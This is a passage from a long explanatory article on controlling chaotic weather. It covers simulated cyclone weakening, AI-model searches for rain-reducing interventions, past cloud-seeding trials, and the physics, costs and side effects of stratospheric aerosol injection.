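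Others deny that a controller must predict everything it wants to influence. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader observed that people cope with weather by finding ways to handle whatever arrives. Similarly, a good pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where the next shot is predictable. Another reader, in the thread on *You can’t predict a game of pinball*, objected that proving the ball's path unpredictable does not show how well anyone could play. Chaos may also help a controller, since it amplifies deliberate pushes as well as errors. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather despite chaos, for example by seeding clouds with particles to bring on rain, but adds that the controller would have to adjust its actions every day to keep up with the growing uncertainty.

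## Steering storms with small, well-timed interventions

The idea that chaos could help a controller goes back to von Neumann, whom people often credit with the maxim that what cannot be predicted can be controlled. The usual source is physicist Freeman Dyson's book *Infinite in All Directions* (1988), which recalls a talk von Neumann gave in Princeton around 1950. In Dyson's account, von Neumann expected meteorologists to use computers to predict the atmosphere's stable processes, and added that "all processes that are unstable we shall control". An unstable process could go either way, so a slight disturbance at the right place and time would decide the outcome.

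Nearly forty years after the talk, Dyson argued that the hope rested on a mistake, because chaotic motion is generally neither predictable nor controllable. The climate physicist Tapio Schneider says in TED's *Can AI predict (and control) the weather?* (2024) that rainmaking programmes have mostly failed.

But Dyson was wrong to rule out controlling chaos in general. Physicists have done it in the laboratory since 1990.

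### How to control a chaotic system

Controlling a chaotic system is much like balancing a broom on a palm. Nobody can predict which way the broom will be leaning a minute from now, but most people can keep it upright with small hand movements because they only need to see which way it is starting to fall and correct it in time. Controlling chaos likewise takes a forecast that is accurate for a short time and frequent corrections.

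Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published the classic method for controlling chaotic systems in 1990. A chaotic system never settles into a repeating pattern, but it keeps passing close to patterns that would repeat if nothing disturbed them. The controller waits until the system comes near the desired pattern, nudges it closer, and nudges it again whenever it starts to drift away. The nudges can be tiny because the system is already close to the pattern. Within a year, other researchers had used the method to steady a chaotically vibrating magnetic ribbon.

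Some advocates of applying this idea to storms call it weather jiu-jitsu, after the martial art in which fighters turn an opponent's weight against them. The leverage depends on how long the push has to grow. If differences between two cyclones double every three days, as Lorenz estimated, a push grows about tenfold in ten days and 25- to 130-fold in two to three weeks, which is probably the limit of useful daily forecasts. Amplifying it a thousandfold would take a month, and nobody could predict its effect that far ahead.

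A well-chosen push can grow faster than a typical forecast error, but the faster a disturbance grows, the sooner its effects become unpredictable. A controller therefore has to act late enough to predict the result but early enough for a small push to matter.

### Hoffman's global controller and the first simulated hurricanes

Ross Hoffman, an American meteorologist, proposed applying this idea to the whole planet in *Controlling the global weather* (2002). He described a feedback system like those that run factories. It would observe the atmosphere, forecast the weather, calculate a set of small disturbances that would improve it, apply them, and start again with new observations. He thought the technology could plausibly exist within several decades. He also warned that a nation controlling its own weather would inevitably control other nations' weather, and raised the possibility of weather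 wars, although a 1977 treaty already banned the hostile use of such techniques.

Hoffman's system can borrow its central calculation from weather forecasting. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (Sawada, 2024) explains that one common form of data assimilation looks for the smallest change to a forecast's starting state that makes the forecast agree with later observations. In 2005 John Henderson, Hoffman and colleagues used the same software but replaced the measure of disagreement with an estimate of the damage a hurricane's winds would do to coastal cities. The software then looked for the smallest change to the present atmosphere that would reduce that damage, and it found suitable changes for a simulation of Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992.

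This showed how to find a push, but the changes extended across the entire storm. Henderson and colleagues also treated one simulation as the truth and compared it with a modified copy. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, object that such an experiment assumes unlimited predictability, whereas a real controller would not know exactly what the storm would do without intervention.

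### Controlling a system that the controller cannot see

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) describes a test that takes this ignorance into account. The test used Lorenz's 1963 model, three equations that describe a very simplified fluid heated from below. Plotted in three dimensions, the model's state traces two loops that resemble a butterfly's wings. It circles one wing and crosses to the other at irregular intervals. The aim was to keep it on one wing.

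The experiment repeats the following steps:

1. A computer runs the equations to produce a "true" history, which the controller never sees.
2. Every eight time steps, the controller receives readings of all three variables with random errors added. A typical error is about 1.4.
3. It uses data assimilation to estimate the present state. This estimate is typically wrong by about 0.32.
4. It runs three forecasts from slightly different versions of the estimate. In the most successful set-up, these cover about 300 steps, or four circuits of a wing.
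5. If any forecast crosses to the other wing, the controller compares it with a forecast that stays. The difference between them gives the direction of the push.
6. The controller applies a push of fixed size to the true system at each of the next seven steps. Then new readings arrive and the cycle starts again.

Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 1,000 cycles for each setting and counted a trial as a success only if the system never changed wings. With pushes of size 0.05 and four-circuit forecasts, 39 of the 40 trials succeeded. At size 0.02, only two did. Larger pushes were no better. At size 0.5, about as far as the system moves by itself in one step, 21 trials succeeded. Pushes in random directions didn't work, and neither did forecasts shorter than about two and a half circuits. The system takes 2.3 circuits on average to change wings, so shorter forecasts gave the controller too little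 warning.

Miyoshi and Sun emphasise that a push of 0.04 in a single variable could be enough, which is 3% of the typical reading error and an eighth of the error in the estimated state. That comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because seven such pushes in the same direction add up to 0.28, nearly as much as the error in the estimate. In the trials with small pushes, many rounds of pushing did not prevent a predicted crossing by themselves, but success fell sharply when the researchers left those rounds out. Control therefore depended on repeated pushing as well as on small pushes having large effects.

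Sawada's 2024 paper adapts Henderson and colleagues' method, but estimates how sensitive the future is to the present directly from the ensemble of forecasts. The controller treats the desired future as if it were an observation, and data assimilation then calculates the push. In the same butterfly model, Sawada's method kept the system on its wing for all 16,000 cycles, with smaller pushes and shorter forecasts than Miyoshi and Sun used. But with long forecasts and a heavy emphasis on the goal, the pushes sometimes became unstable, and in one setting the system left the butterfly altogether.

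Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, moved on to a ring of 40 linked variables, a crude model of the weather around a circle of latitude. Their controller could avoid extreme values even with incomplete readings. Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method*, used the same ring with readings at only half the points. His controller acted only when its forecast for roughly a day ahead exceeded a level that the system reaches about 0.1% of the time. He also restricted the pushes to places near the predicted extreme and discarded the smallest ones because no real device could deliver them, writing that harnessing the flap of a butterfly's wings is "beyond human capability".

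Liu, Huang and Lall (2025), in *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model*, added seasons and random noise to another small Lorenz model, in which a jet stream exchanges energy with large eddies. Their controller acts only when a measure of local instability, or the estimated chance of entering a dangerous state, crosses a threshold. They suggest that the internal states of AI weather models could eventually provide similar signals for the real atmosphere.

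All of these systems are tiny compared with a weather model, which tracks millions of quantities. The butterfly model has only three, so a controller that changes one of them is acting directly on a third of the system. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes the experiment and concludes that deflecting hurricanes remains far off.

### A simulated cyclone

In October 2025, Sawada and colleagues reported an attempt to weaken a simulated tropical cyclone, the general name for hurricanes and typhoons. As far as they knew, it was the first test of this kind in a realistic atmospheric model. The simulation covered a square 2,000 kilometres across, divided into boxes 5 kilometres wide with 50 layers. They ran 101 versions with slightly different initial humidity, picked one at random as the hidden "true" storm, and gave the controller the other 100 as its forecast ensemble.

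The controller first estimated the state of the storm from four days of hourly readings. Then, every hour for 72 hours, it forecast one hour ahead and calculated where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. The goal was to raise the pressure at the storm's centre from about 955 hectopascals to 960, since a cyclone with a higher central pressure has weaker winds. Sawada and colleagues allowed the controller only to remove vapour, and only within 500 kilometres of the eye.

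They also varied how selective the controller was. At each point, they divided the calculated push by the uncertainty of the estimate there, and treated only the points where this ratio reached a set fraction of the largest one. With a fraction of zero, nearly every box near the storm received some treatment. The storm weakened at every setting up to 0.925, although the more selective controllers took longer than a day to have a clear effect. At 0.95 the treatment had no consistent effect.

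The successful controllers removed moisture about 250 kilometres from the centre, upwind of the strongest thunderstorms. The drier air carried less water into the eyewall, the ring of tall clouds around the eye. Less water condensed there, so the clouds released less heat, the warm core cooled, and the winds weakened. This mechanism emerged from the differences between the 100 forecasts, without anyone programming it into the controller.

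An earlier study of cooling the sea under a cyclone found that around 100,000 square kilometres would have to be treated. Sawada and colleagues estimate that the treated area could be under 1,000 square kilometres at any one time if the controller keeps moving it. But over 72 hours, patches of that size could cover as much as 72,000 square kilometres in total if none overlapped.

The treatment within each patch was also strong. The controller removed about half a gram of vapour per kilogram of air from the lowest 500 metres, which Sawada and colleagues equate with cutting evaporation from the sea by 25–50%. They point to films of surfactant, a soap-like substance, which have cut evaporation by up to 50% under ideal conditions. A cyclone's waves would probably tear such a film apart, and the crew would have to treat a new patch every hour during the storm.

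The controller had an easier task in the simulation than it would have in a real storm. The same model produced both the simulated storm and the forecasts, so the forecasts had no errors of physics. The controller received readings of wind, temperature and humidity from every second box in each direction, with wind errors of only 0.1 metres per second. No existing observing network comes close to that inside a cyclone. Sawada and colleagues have not yet measured how often the method succeeds across many storms, and they say they aimed to offer a way to search for interventions, not to show that cyclones are controllable.

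This experiment also may not have relied much on chaos. A one-hour forecast gives a small push little time to grow, and the controller had to keep pushing hard. It seems to have worked more by cutting off a storm's fuel at a well-chosen spot.

### How much power a storm has

An average hurricane releases heat at about 600 terawatts as its water vapour condenses, according to the US government's Hurricane Research Division. That is 30 times the rate at which humanity uses energy. Only about 1.5 terawatts goes into keeping the winds blowing against friction, but even that equals the output of some 1,500 large power stations, so nobody could stop a hurricane by opposing it directly.

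Sawada and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the power a well-targeted intervention would need instead. Removing half a gram per kilogram from 500 metres of air over 1,000 square kilometres takes out nearly 300,000 tonnes of water vapour. Condensing that much vapour in an hour releases heat at about 200 gigawatts. This is one three-thousandth of the hurricane's total, which suggests that choosing the right place greatly reduces the power needed. It is still the output of about 200 large power stations, and it would have to be handled at sea and moved every hour.

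Blocking evaporation avoids most of that burden, because the controller doesn't have to remove vapour already in the air. So the best hope is a small intervention that controls a large flow or sets off a larger change. A superintelligence might well design a better film to cover the sea, or find a place where a small change would affect the storm more. It would still have to get the material to the storm in time, and the amount needed depends on the area of sea.

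### Why control wears off

Weather from outside flows into any region a controller treats. *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems* (Sawada, 2026) works out how quickly this inflow undoes the control.

Sawada compares weather control to weather forecasting. A forecaster adjusts a simulated atmosphere to match the real one, while a controller would adjust the real atmosphere to match a chosen simulation. Forecasters succeed because they can alter the simulation everywhere, by any amount. Nobody can do that to the actual air, so Sawada concludes that making the whole atmosphere follow a chosen path is impossible in practice. He therefore asks only how long actuators can keep the difference between real and desired weather in one region below its starting size.

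His approximate answer is

*T* = (1/λ) × ln[(γ + λ) × *e*_in / (*b* × *e*_out)]

where ln is the natural logarithm and

- *T* is the control window, the time for which the control holds;
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which differences grow outside the region;
- γ (gamma) is the rate at which the actuators shrink differences inside it;
- *b* is the strength of the flow of outside differences into the region;
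- *e*_in is the initial difference between the real and desired weather inside the region;
- *e*_out is the same difference outside it.

The formula comes from balancing the inflow of differences from outside, which grow exponentially, against their removal by the actuators. The difference that remains inside is about *b*/(γ + λ) times the difference outside. The window closes when the difference inside grows as large as the one the controller started with.

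Suppose λ is 0.5 per day, so differences outside double roughly every day and a half. If γ is 2 per day, *b* is 0.5 per day, and the initial differences inside and outside are equal, the control lasts 3.2 days. The next table changes one quantity at a time. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe a measured storm.

| Change to the example | Control window |
|---|---|
| None | 3.2 days |
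| Actuators 10 times stronger | 7.4 days |
| Actuators 100 times stronger | 12.0 days |
| Flow into the region halved | 4.6 days |
| Differences outside grow half as fast | 6.0 days |
| Initial difference 10 times larger inside than outside | 7.8 days |

Each tenfold increase in actuator strength adds between four and five days, the same diminishing return that better measurements bring in forecasting. A superintelligence that built a hundred times more hardware would gain less than nine days.

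The last row of the table shows an easier approach, which is to choose a target that differs from the natural weather only inside the treated region. Air flowing in from outside then needs little correction. Removing the rain from one isolated thunderstorm meets this condition, but moving an entire weather front doesn't. Choosing such targets is a computational problem, so better forecasts and a wider search could help a great deal.

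Sawada tested the theory on an equation whose solutions form chaotic, shifting patterns on a square, using 100 pairs of starting states. Actuators covering the whole square could bring the system to its target if they were dense and strong enough. The same actuators placed only in a small central area could hold that area to the target only briefly, before differences from outside became dominant. The actuators' strength varied little between pairs, but how long they held the area varied widely, and the ratio of inside to outside differences accounted for some of that variation. The formula did not predict this time exactly, because it treats the flow into the region as constant and assumes that differences are small.

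The formula also describes holding the weather to one target. When the window closes, the controller can choose a new target that is still within reach, as it would under most proposals for controlling storms. But it then can't choose the weather weeks ahead, only keep picking the least harmful of the outcomes still available.

### Searching for pushes with weather models

Finding the right intervention means testing many, and physical weather models are slow. Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, simulated a single rain cloud in a vertical slice of air, 40 columns wide and 97 layers high. They altered the starting temperature in one box at a time, reran the model for each of the 3,880 boxes, and recorded how the rain changed. From these results they calculated the smallest combination of changes that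 would cut the rain everywhere by 10%. When they applied these changes in the full model, the rainfall almost exactly matched the target. A 20% cut was less accurate, because the effects of larger changes no longer add up.

The runs took about four hours for one small cloud, which would be too slow in an emergency. Higuchi, Nagai and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design*, cut the number of runs to 300 or fewer by using search methods that choose each trial based on the results of earlier ones. They compared four such methods for reducing rain by altering the wind in chosen boxes. Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how untried options would perform and updates the estimate after each run, worked best, especially when it had many quantities to choose. Neither team specified a device that could make the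 changes.

AI weather models make the search much faster. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, used GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that generates a forecast by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. At each stage, they nudged the process towards less rain in a target area. They tested this on all 219 cases in 2022 where rainfall exceeded an extreme threshold, and each search took 8.4 seconds. The weakest version cut the forecast rain in the target area by 31% and the strongest by 85%. Some of the forecast rain moved to neighbouring areas, as one would expect if the method were shifting real moisture.

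Ueyama and colleagues compared this with an existing method for attacking AI forecasts, which alters the input directly to get the desired output. The attack cut the forecast rain by 95%. But in some cases the rain vanished with no change nearby, and the largest alterations were high in the atmosphere, where they should have had little influence on such rain. The attack had exploited a flaw in the neural network, which someone looking for ways to control storms could mistake for a way to change a real storm.

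Their method is less prone to this, but their evidence can't rule it out. They fed the changes into GraphCast, which predicted less rain in examples from India and Brazil and a partial reduction in a typhoon over Japan. GraphCast learned from the same kind of reconstructed past weather as GenCast, so the two may share faults. The team did not test the changes in a physical model. They note that an artificial change can upset the balance between wind, temperature and pressure, and may then die away quickly under the physical equations.

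An AI model that lacks the butterfly effect would also exaggerate how reliably a push works, especially one made days ahead. Small errors hardly grow in such a model, so a push leads to the same result almost every time. In the real atmosphere, unmeasured thunderstorms would be growing between the push and the target, and could make its effect less predictable. The model could miss real opportunities too, because a tiny disturbance that would grow in the atmosphere may fade in the network. These errors probably matter less over the 12-hour interval that Ueyama and colleagues used than they would for steering a hurricane over a week. Such a model is best used to find candidate pushes to test in a physical model.

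The two lines of research also differ on what anyone could change. Sawada and colleagues weakened their cyclone solely by drying the air above the sea. Ueyama and colleagues ruled out changing humidity, because the open ocean replaces lost moisture faster than a controller could remove it. If Ueyama and colleagues are right, drying the air would work only if someone found a way to block evaporation.

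### What people have tried outdoors

The best-known attempt to weaken hurricanes began on 16 September 1961, when an American aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into the eyewall of Hurricane Esther. Silver iodide crystals resemble ice, so water droplets that are still liquid below freezing turn to ice around them and release heat. Instruments on another aircraft recorded less wind energy near the eyewall afterwards. This led to Project Stormfury, which ran from 1962 until the early 1980s. Its scientists hoped that seeding the clouds just outside the eyewall would create a new, wider eyewall, and that the winds would slow as the ring widened, the way a spinning skater slows when she stretches out her arms.

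The project seeded four hurricanes on eight days, and on four of those days the winds fell by 10–30%. This looked like success until researchers observed that many unseeded hurricanes formed a new outer eyewall and weakened on their own. Hurricanes also turned out to contain plenty of natural ice and very little of the supercooled water that the seeding needed. In 1985 Hugh Willoughby and colleagues reviewed the project and concluded that its effects could not be distinguished from the storms' natural behaviour.

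Seeding winter clouds has a better record. In early 2017, scientists in the SNOWIE experiment flew back and forth across the wind over the mountains of Idaho, releasing silver iodide. Radar then showed zigzag lines of snow that matched the aircraft's path, shifted downwind, a pattern that would not occur naturally. The team measured about 700,000 cubic metres of water in the extra snow from three of these flights, which is as much rain as an average hurricane drops in about three seconds.

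SNOWIE's clouds contained liquid water that was ready to freeze, so the crystals only had to start the freezing. Miyoshi and Sun point out that seeding works only where the air already holds enough moisture, which limits its use against high-impact weather. The US Government Accountability Office reviewed cloud seeding in 2024 and reported estimates of extra rain and snow ranging from zero to 20%. It found that a shortage of reliable evidence made the technique hard to evaluate.

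Japan has set the most ambitious official goal. Its government-funded Moonshot research programme aims to use weather control to make heavy rain and extreme winds less dangerous by 2050. The programme paid for the cyclone and GenCast studies, and it includes work on the social side of weather control. Ohtsuka and colleagues acknowledge that no study has yet controlled severe weather in the real world.

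Proving that an intervention works outdoors would take years. Suppose seeding adds 10% to the rain from clouds whose rainfall naturally varies by about 50%. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 400 seeded clouds and 400 unseeded ones to detect the difference reliably. Better forecasts would let researchers compare each cloud with a prediction of what it would have done untreated. If that cut the unexplained variation to 20%, about 63 of each would be enough. With the same variation and size of effect, a trial of a hurricane treatment would need about 126 storms. The Atlantic produces about seven hurricanes a year, so the trial would take 18 years there, or about three if researchers could include every storm of that strength in the world.

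## Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

Cooling the whole planet is in one way easier than weakening a hurricane, because the controller doesn't need to know where any storm is. Volcanoes have repeatedly cooled the planet by putting particles into the stratosphere. The difficulties are lifting enough material every year and dealing with winds that spread the particles over whole hemispheres.

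### From release to fallout

The stratosphere is the layer of air above the weather. It starts about 16 or 17 kilometres up in the tropics and lower towards the poles. Rain rarely forms there, so fine particles can stay for about a year, whereas rain washes them out of the lower air within days or weeks.

Most researchers assume that aircraft would release sulfur dioxide (SO2), a gas that volcanoes also emit. Over a few weeks it reacts to form sulfuric acid, which takes up water and condenses into droplets. Because the added oxygen and water come from the surrounding air, aircraft would have to lift less than half of the droplets' final mass (Vattioni, Peter and colleagues, 2025, *Injecting solid particles into the stratosphere could mitigate global warming*).

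Winds carry the droplets around the globe within weeks. Spreading north and south takes months and depends on a slow circulation in which stratospheric air rises over the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks. The air rises only about nine metres a day, but that is enough to hold up particles less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. How evenly the droplets spread therefore depends heavily on where the SO2 is released. *Impacts of hemispheric solar geoengineering on tropical cyclone frequency* describes simulations that released the same amount of SO2 at different heights and latitudes. Only releases 23 to 28 kilometres up, at the equator or 15° north, spread about evenly over both hemispheres. Releases between 16 and 23 kilometres stayed mostly in the northern hemisphere, and those below 15 kilometres mostly missed the stratosphere and soon washed out.

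The droplets scatter some sunlight back to space. According to *On Nucleation Pathways and Particle Size Distribution Evolutions*, they cool most effectively at sizes of 200 to 300 nanometres (billionths of a metre), somewhat less than the wavelength of visible light. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) at Stardust Labs, an Israeli company developing SAI, estimate in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* that reflecting 1% of sunlight takes only about 10 milligrams of particles above each square metre of the Earth, or 5 million tonnes in total.

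Eventually the circulation carries the droplets down into the lower air outside the tropics, and rain removes them. In Vattioni and colleagues' model, the droplets stay aloft for an average of 0.86 years, and other estimates are as high as two years. An operator would have to keep replacing the layer for as long as anyone wanted the cooling.

### What Pinatubo showed

The best natural test came in June 1991, when Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put 15 to 20 million tonnes of SO2 into the stratosphere. The cloud circled the Earth in about three weeks. Early in 1992, James Hansen's group at NASA used a climate model to predict that the world would cool by about half a degree Celsius, and it did. Columbia Climate School's *How Hard Is It to Dim the Sun?* (2025) gives the cooling as nearly one degree Celsius for several years, about twice the usual figure. The difference may be a unit error,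 since half a degree Celsius is nearly one degree Fahrenheit.

The Pinatubo eruption confirmed the basic physics at full scale, including how the droplets fall out of the stratosphere, since temperatures recovered within about three years. It is a weaker guide to a permanent programme because the layer thinned before the oceans had time to respond. If the peak forcing of roughly −3 W/m² had lasted, the usual estimates imply that the Earth would eventually have cooled by more than 2 °C. Pinatubo's droplets also formed in a nearly clean stratosphere, while those from a permanent programme would keep colliding with droplets from earlier flights.

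### Why each extra tonne cools less

*Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (Kebrich, Kamp et al., 2025) uses an estimate that 20 million tonnes of SO2 a year would produce a forcing of about −2.5 W/m² and cool the Earth by 2 °C, or 0.1 °C for each million tonnes a year. The earlier studies it cites assumed 5 to 15 million tonnes a year for 1 to 1.5 °C of cooling, or 0.1 to 0.2 °C for each million tonnes a year.

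On these figures, each kilogram of SO2 keeps out about 64 kilowatts of sunlight for a year. Over the year, that adds up to roughly 45,000 times the energy an aircraft would use if it burned a kilogram of fuel to deliver the SO2.

Each additional tonne of sulfur cools the planet less as the programme grows, because the droplets get bigger. Fresh sulfuric acid condenses on existing droplets, and small droplets collide and merge. A kilogram of droplets with radius *r* and density ρ has a total cross-section of 3/(4ρ*r*), so doubling the radius halves the area that intercepts sunlight. It also makes the droplets fall two to four times as fast. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (McGraw and Polvani, 2025) compared layers of equal optical thickness made of droplets with radii of 0.70 and 0.35 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The layer with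 smaller droplets needed half as much sulfur.

The largest well-studied case is the Geoengineering Large Ensemble (GLENS), a set of 20 simulations with an American climate model, described in *Impacts of Sulfate Injection Geoengineering on Particulate Matter* (Xia, Robock and Tilmes, 2026). The simulations assume very high greenhouse gas emissions, which would otherwise warm the world by about 4.5 °C by the end of the century. From 2020, simulated injections of sulfur dioxide (SO2) at 15° and 30° north and south, adjusted each year by an algorithm, hold the temperature at its 2020 level. The injections reach 53 million tonnes a year in 2100, about three times what Mount Pinatubo released in its 1991 eruption.

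This works out at 0.085 degrees per million tonnes, a little below Kebrich and colleagues' figure. Comparing different models is a rough way to measure diminishing returns, and their results differ more for small programmes. Xia and colleagues mention an earlier study in which only 2 million tonnes a year offset a whole degree. Much of the uncertainty is about the first hours after release, when the plumes behind the aircraft are too narrow for a global model to resolve. Better control of droplet size in these plumes could perhaps halve the tonnage, and a superintelligence could plausibly help work out how to do this.

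### Aircraft, money and sulfur

To release particles in the tropical stratosphere, an aircraft has to fly well above 17 kilometres, which airliners can't do. *Stratospheric Albedo Modification by Aerosol Injection* (2009) discusses an old proposal to use the KC-135, an American military tanker, but its ceiling is only about 15 kilometres (50,000 feet). Existing jets could reach the stratosphere nearer the poles, but the particles would come down sooner and cool mainly the high latitudes. According to *Stratospheric aerosol injection can weaken the carbon dioxide greenhouse effect*, specialised aircraft could already deliver material to about 20 kilometres, but reaching 30 remains difficult. Rockets, guns and balloons are possible alternatives to aircraft.

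Spector, Kislev and colleagues (2026), also at Stardust, estimate in *Composite sub-micron solid particles* that releasing 10 million tonnes a year would take about 500 aircraft. They assume each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and spends half that time releasing material. The estimate is for their larger design, which carries 20 tonnes, while their smaller first aircraft would carry 5. The table assumes 1,000 flights per aircraft per year, as their estimate implies.

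| Material per year | Payload | Flights per day | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tonnes | 20 tonnes | 1,400 | 500 |
| 10 million tonnes | 5 tonnes | 5,500 | 2,000 |
| 53 million tonnes (GLENS in 2100) | 20 tonnes | 7,300 | 2,650 |

Nobody has built an aircraft of this kind in any number, but the estimated cost is small for something that affects the whole world. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) estimated about $8 billion a year for a million tonnes: $6 billion for 150 purpose-built aircraft and $2 billion for fuel. Spector and colleagues aim for at most a few dollars per kilogram, so 10 million tonnes might cost $20–40 billion a year. A commonly quoted estimate is about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. All these figures are for aircraft that exist only as designs, and new aircraft often cost more than their designers expect.

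Sulfur is easier to find. Ten million tonnes of SO2 contain 5 million tonnes of sulfur, and the world produces around 80 million tonnes of sulfur a year, mostly by cleaning oil and gas. The GLENS scenario would require about a third of that amount a year by 2100, and the supply would shrink if the world gave up fossil fuels.

### What the cooling misses and what it adds

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) doesn't remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the gas would keep dissolving in the sea and making it more acidic even if the planet cooled. The cooling would last only as long as the flights continued, so a sudden stop would quickly bring back the warming that SAI had masked.

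Rainfall doesn't return to its old pattern either. Carbon dioxide warms both the air and the surface, while dimming the Sun mainly cools the surface, where water evaporates. When the dimming offsets the warming, evaporation and rainfall end up slightly lower. In GLENS, average global rainfall fell as the injections grew. Average rainfall over land hardly changed, but some regions became much wetter or drier.

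The particles also affect rain directly. McGraw and Polvani isolated this effect by holding sea temperatures fixed, so that the ocean could not cool. They tested a particle layer thick enough for a large programme late in the century, using one model fine enough to simulate storm clouds over a long strip of tropical ocean and another that covered the globe. Tropical rainfall decreased by 2.1% in both. The particles absorb infrared heat rising from below, and the warmed stratosphere radiates more heat downwards. This warms the air just below the stratosphere and makes it harder for moist air to rise. Fewer high clouds then form, which offsets part of the effect, but models cannot determine how much. McGraw and Polvani conclude that anyone who deployed SAI soon would risk doing so without reliable predictions of its effects on rainfall.

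Heating the stratosphere also lets in more water vapour. In Vattioni and colleagues' simulation, injecting 5 million tonnes of SO2 a year warmed the tropical stratosphere by up to 2.5 degrees, which raised the amount of water vapour in the lower stratosphere by 18%. The extra vapour traps heat, offsetting a little of the cooling, and speeds up some of the reactions that destroy ozone.

Most of the stratosphere's chlorine, much of it left over from old refrigerants and spray cans, sits in two compounds that do not attack ozone. On the surface of a particle, these compounds can react with each other and release chlorine gas. Sunlight splits the gas into atoms, and each atom can destroy many ozone molecules before something binds it again. Sulfate droplets also use up nitrogen compounds that would otherwise bind the chlorine.

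Some side effects look smaller than people might expect. In GLENS, the injected sulfate that falls out late in the century roughly equals the drop in the scenario's industrial sulfate emissions, though more of it lands in clean places such as Greenland, the Himalayas and the Southern Ocean. Xia and colleagues found less fine-particle pollution at ground level overall than in the same warming scenario without injections, because wetter deserts produced less dust and slower winds threw up less sea salt. The sky would be whiter, and Kebrich and colleagues calculate that solar panels would lose 0.25% to 4% of their annual output depending on the region, and up to 12% in northern Europe in summer. But the cost of an all-renewable energy system would change by half a per cent at most.

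### Solid particles

Sulfate heats the stratosphere and damages the ozone layer, so researchers have looked for other materials. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* lists calcite (the main mineral in limestone), alumina, titanium dioxide, zirconium dioxide, silicon carbide and synthetic diamond, among others. Vattioni and colleagues simulated releasing 5 million tonnes a year of calcite or alumina grains at about 20 kilometres, between 30° north and 30° south. Calcite warmed the tropical stratosphere by 0.8 degrees at most. But solids, unlike SO2, gain no mass from the air, so about 50% more tonnage had to be lifted for the same forcing.

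The effect on ozone is much less certain. Under the most reasonable assumptions about the chemistry, a forcing of −1 W/m² changed ozone very little, but under less likely ones the result ranged from a 14% loss to a 4% gain. Nobody has measured well enough how these minerals react with the dilute acidic gases of the stratosphere. Lostier, Segev and colleagues (2026), a collaboration between a French laboratory and Stardust, have begun to do so in *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection*. They estimate that, at stratospheric concentrations, hydrogen chloride covers ten thousand times as much of a calcite surface as of amorphous silica, a glass-like form of sand, and infer that silica would destroy much less ozone. However, they did not measure the ozone-destroying reaction itself, and they worked at room temperature, about 80 degrees warmer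 than the lower stratosphere.

Miranda Hack, Faye McNeill and their colleagues at Columbia University examined the engineering in a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*. According to Columbia Climate School, they found that the world does not have enough diamond, and that demand for zirconium or titanium minerals would strain supply chains and raise prices. Alumina and calcite are plentiful enough, but all the candidates form clumps because grains this small stick together. Clumps reflect less sunlight per tonne than separate grains, and researchers know even less about their effects on the climate. Hack doubts that the benefits would match those in published simulations, which mostly assume perfect particles in the right places.

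Stardust is trying to solve this by designing new particles. Three Israeli physicists founded the company in 2023 (Marcus, *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*). It has raised $75 million and wants governments as its customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its first particle is a silica sphere up to about 500 nanometres across, with a water-repellent coating that makes it less sticky and less reactive. Its second, still in development, has a calcite core inside a silica shell and would absorb less heat. Spector and colleagues expect the first to reflect a substantial fraction of 1% of sunlight before it heats the stratosphere too much, and the second to reflect more than 1%. They also propose adding harmless tracer elements, so that an aircraft could collect a particle and identify when and where it was released. This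 would make small trials possible, which sulfate doesn't allow because the stratosphere already holds hundreds of thousands of tonnes of it.

These are the company's own results, and one of its numbers looks optimistic. Spector and colleagues require a forcing of 0.25 W/m² for each million tonnes, or 4 million tonnes per W/m². Kebrich and colleagues' figure for SO2 is 8 million tonnes, and adding the extra 50% that Vattioni and colleagues give for calcite or alumina would make it 12 million. Small programmes get more forcing from each tonne, so the real gap is probably narrower, but Stardust's particles would still have to outperform the minerals in that model by a good margin. Supplying 10 million tonnes a year would also mean expanding production more than ten thousandfold, because the process that makes Stardust's uniform spheres yields only hundreds of tonnes a year worldwide. Factories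 do make more than 3 million tonnes a year of precipitated silica, but that is a less uniform product and cheaper, at about a dollar a kilogram.

Waxman and colleagues propose strict safety limits for SAI. It should reduce average ozone by no more than 1 Dobson unit, about 0.3% of the total, and warm the lower tropical stratosphere by no more than 1.5 degrees. In Vattioni and colleagues' model, 5 million tonnes of SO2 is enough to exceed the warming limit. The ozone limit is about one-fortieth of the worst-case loss from solid particles. Waxman and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is slightly below what current instruments can detect as a trend, so an operator might exceed it without knowing.

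### Why SAI cannot set each region's climate

Madrid, Ankara, Beijing and New York all lie close to 40° north. Stratospheric winds would carry particles released over any one of them past the others within weeks, so nobody could keep a thicker layer over Spain alone. Waxman and colleagues therefore require an SAI system to control the forcing in bands of latitude 20 degrees wide, and set no requirement for longitude. They also require predictable local effects, but define "local" as an average over one month and about 1,000 kilometres, because north–south mixing blurs finer detail within a month.

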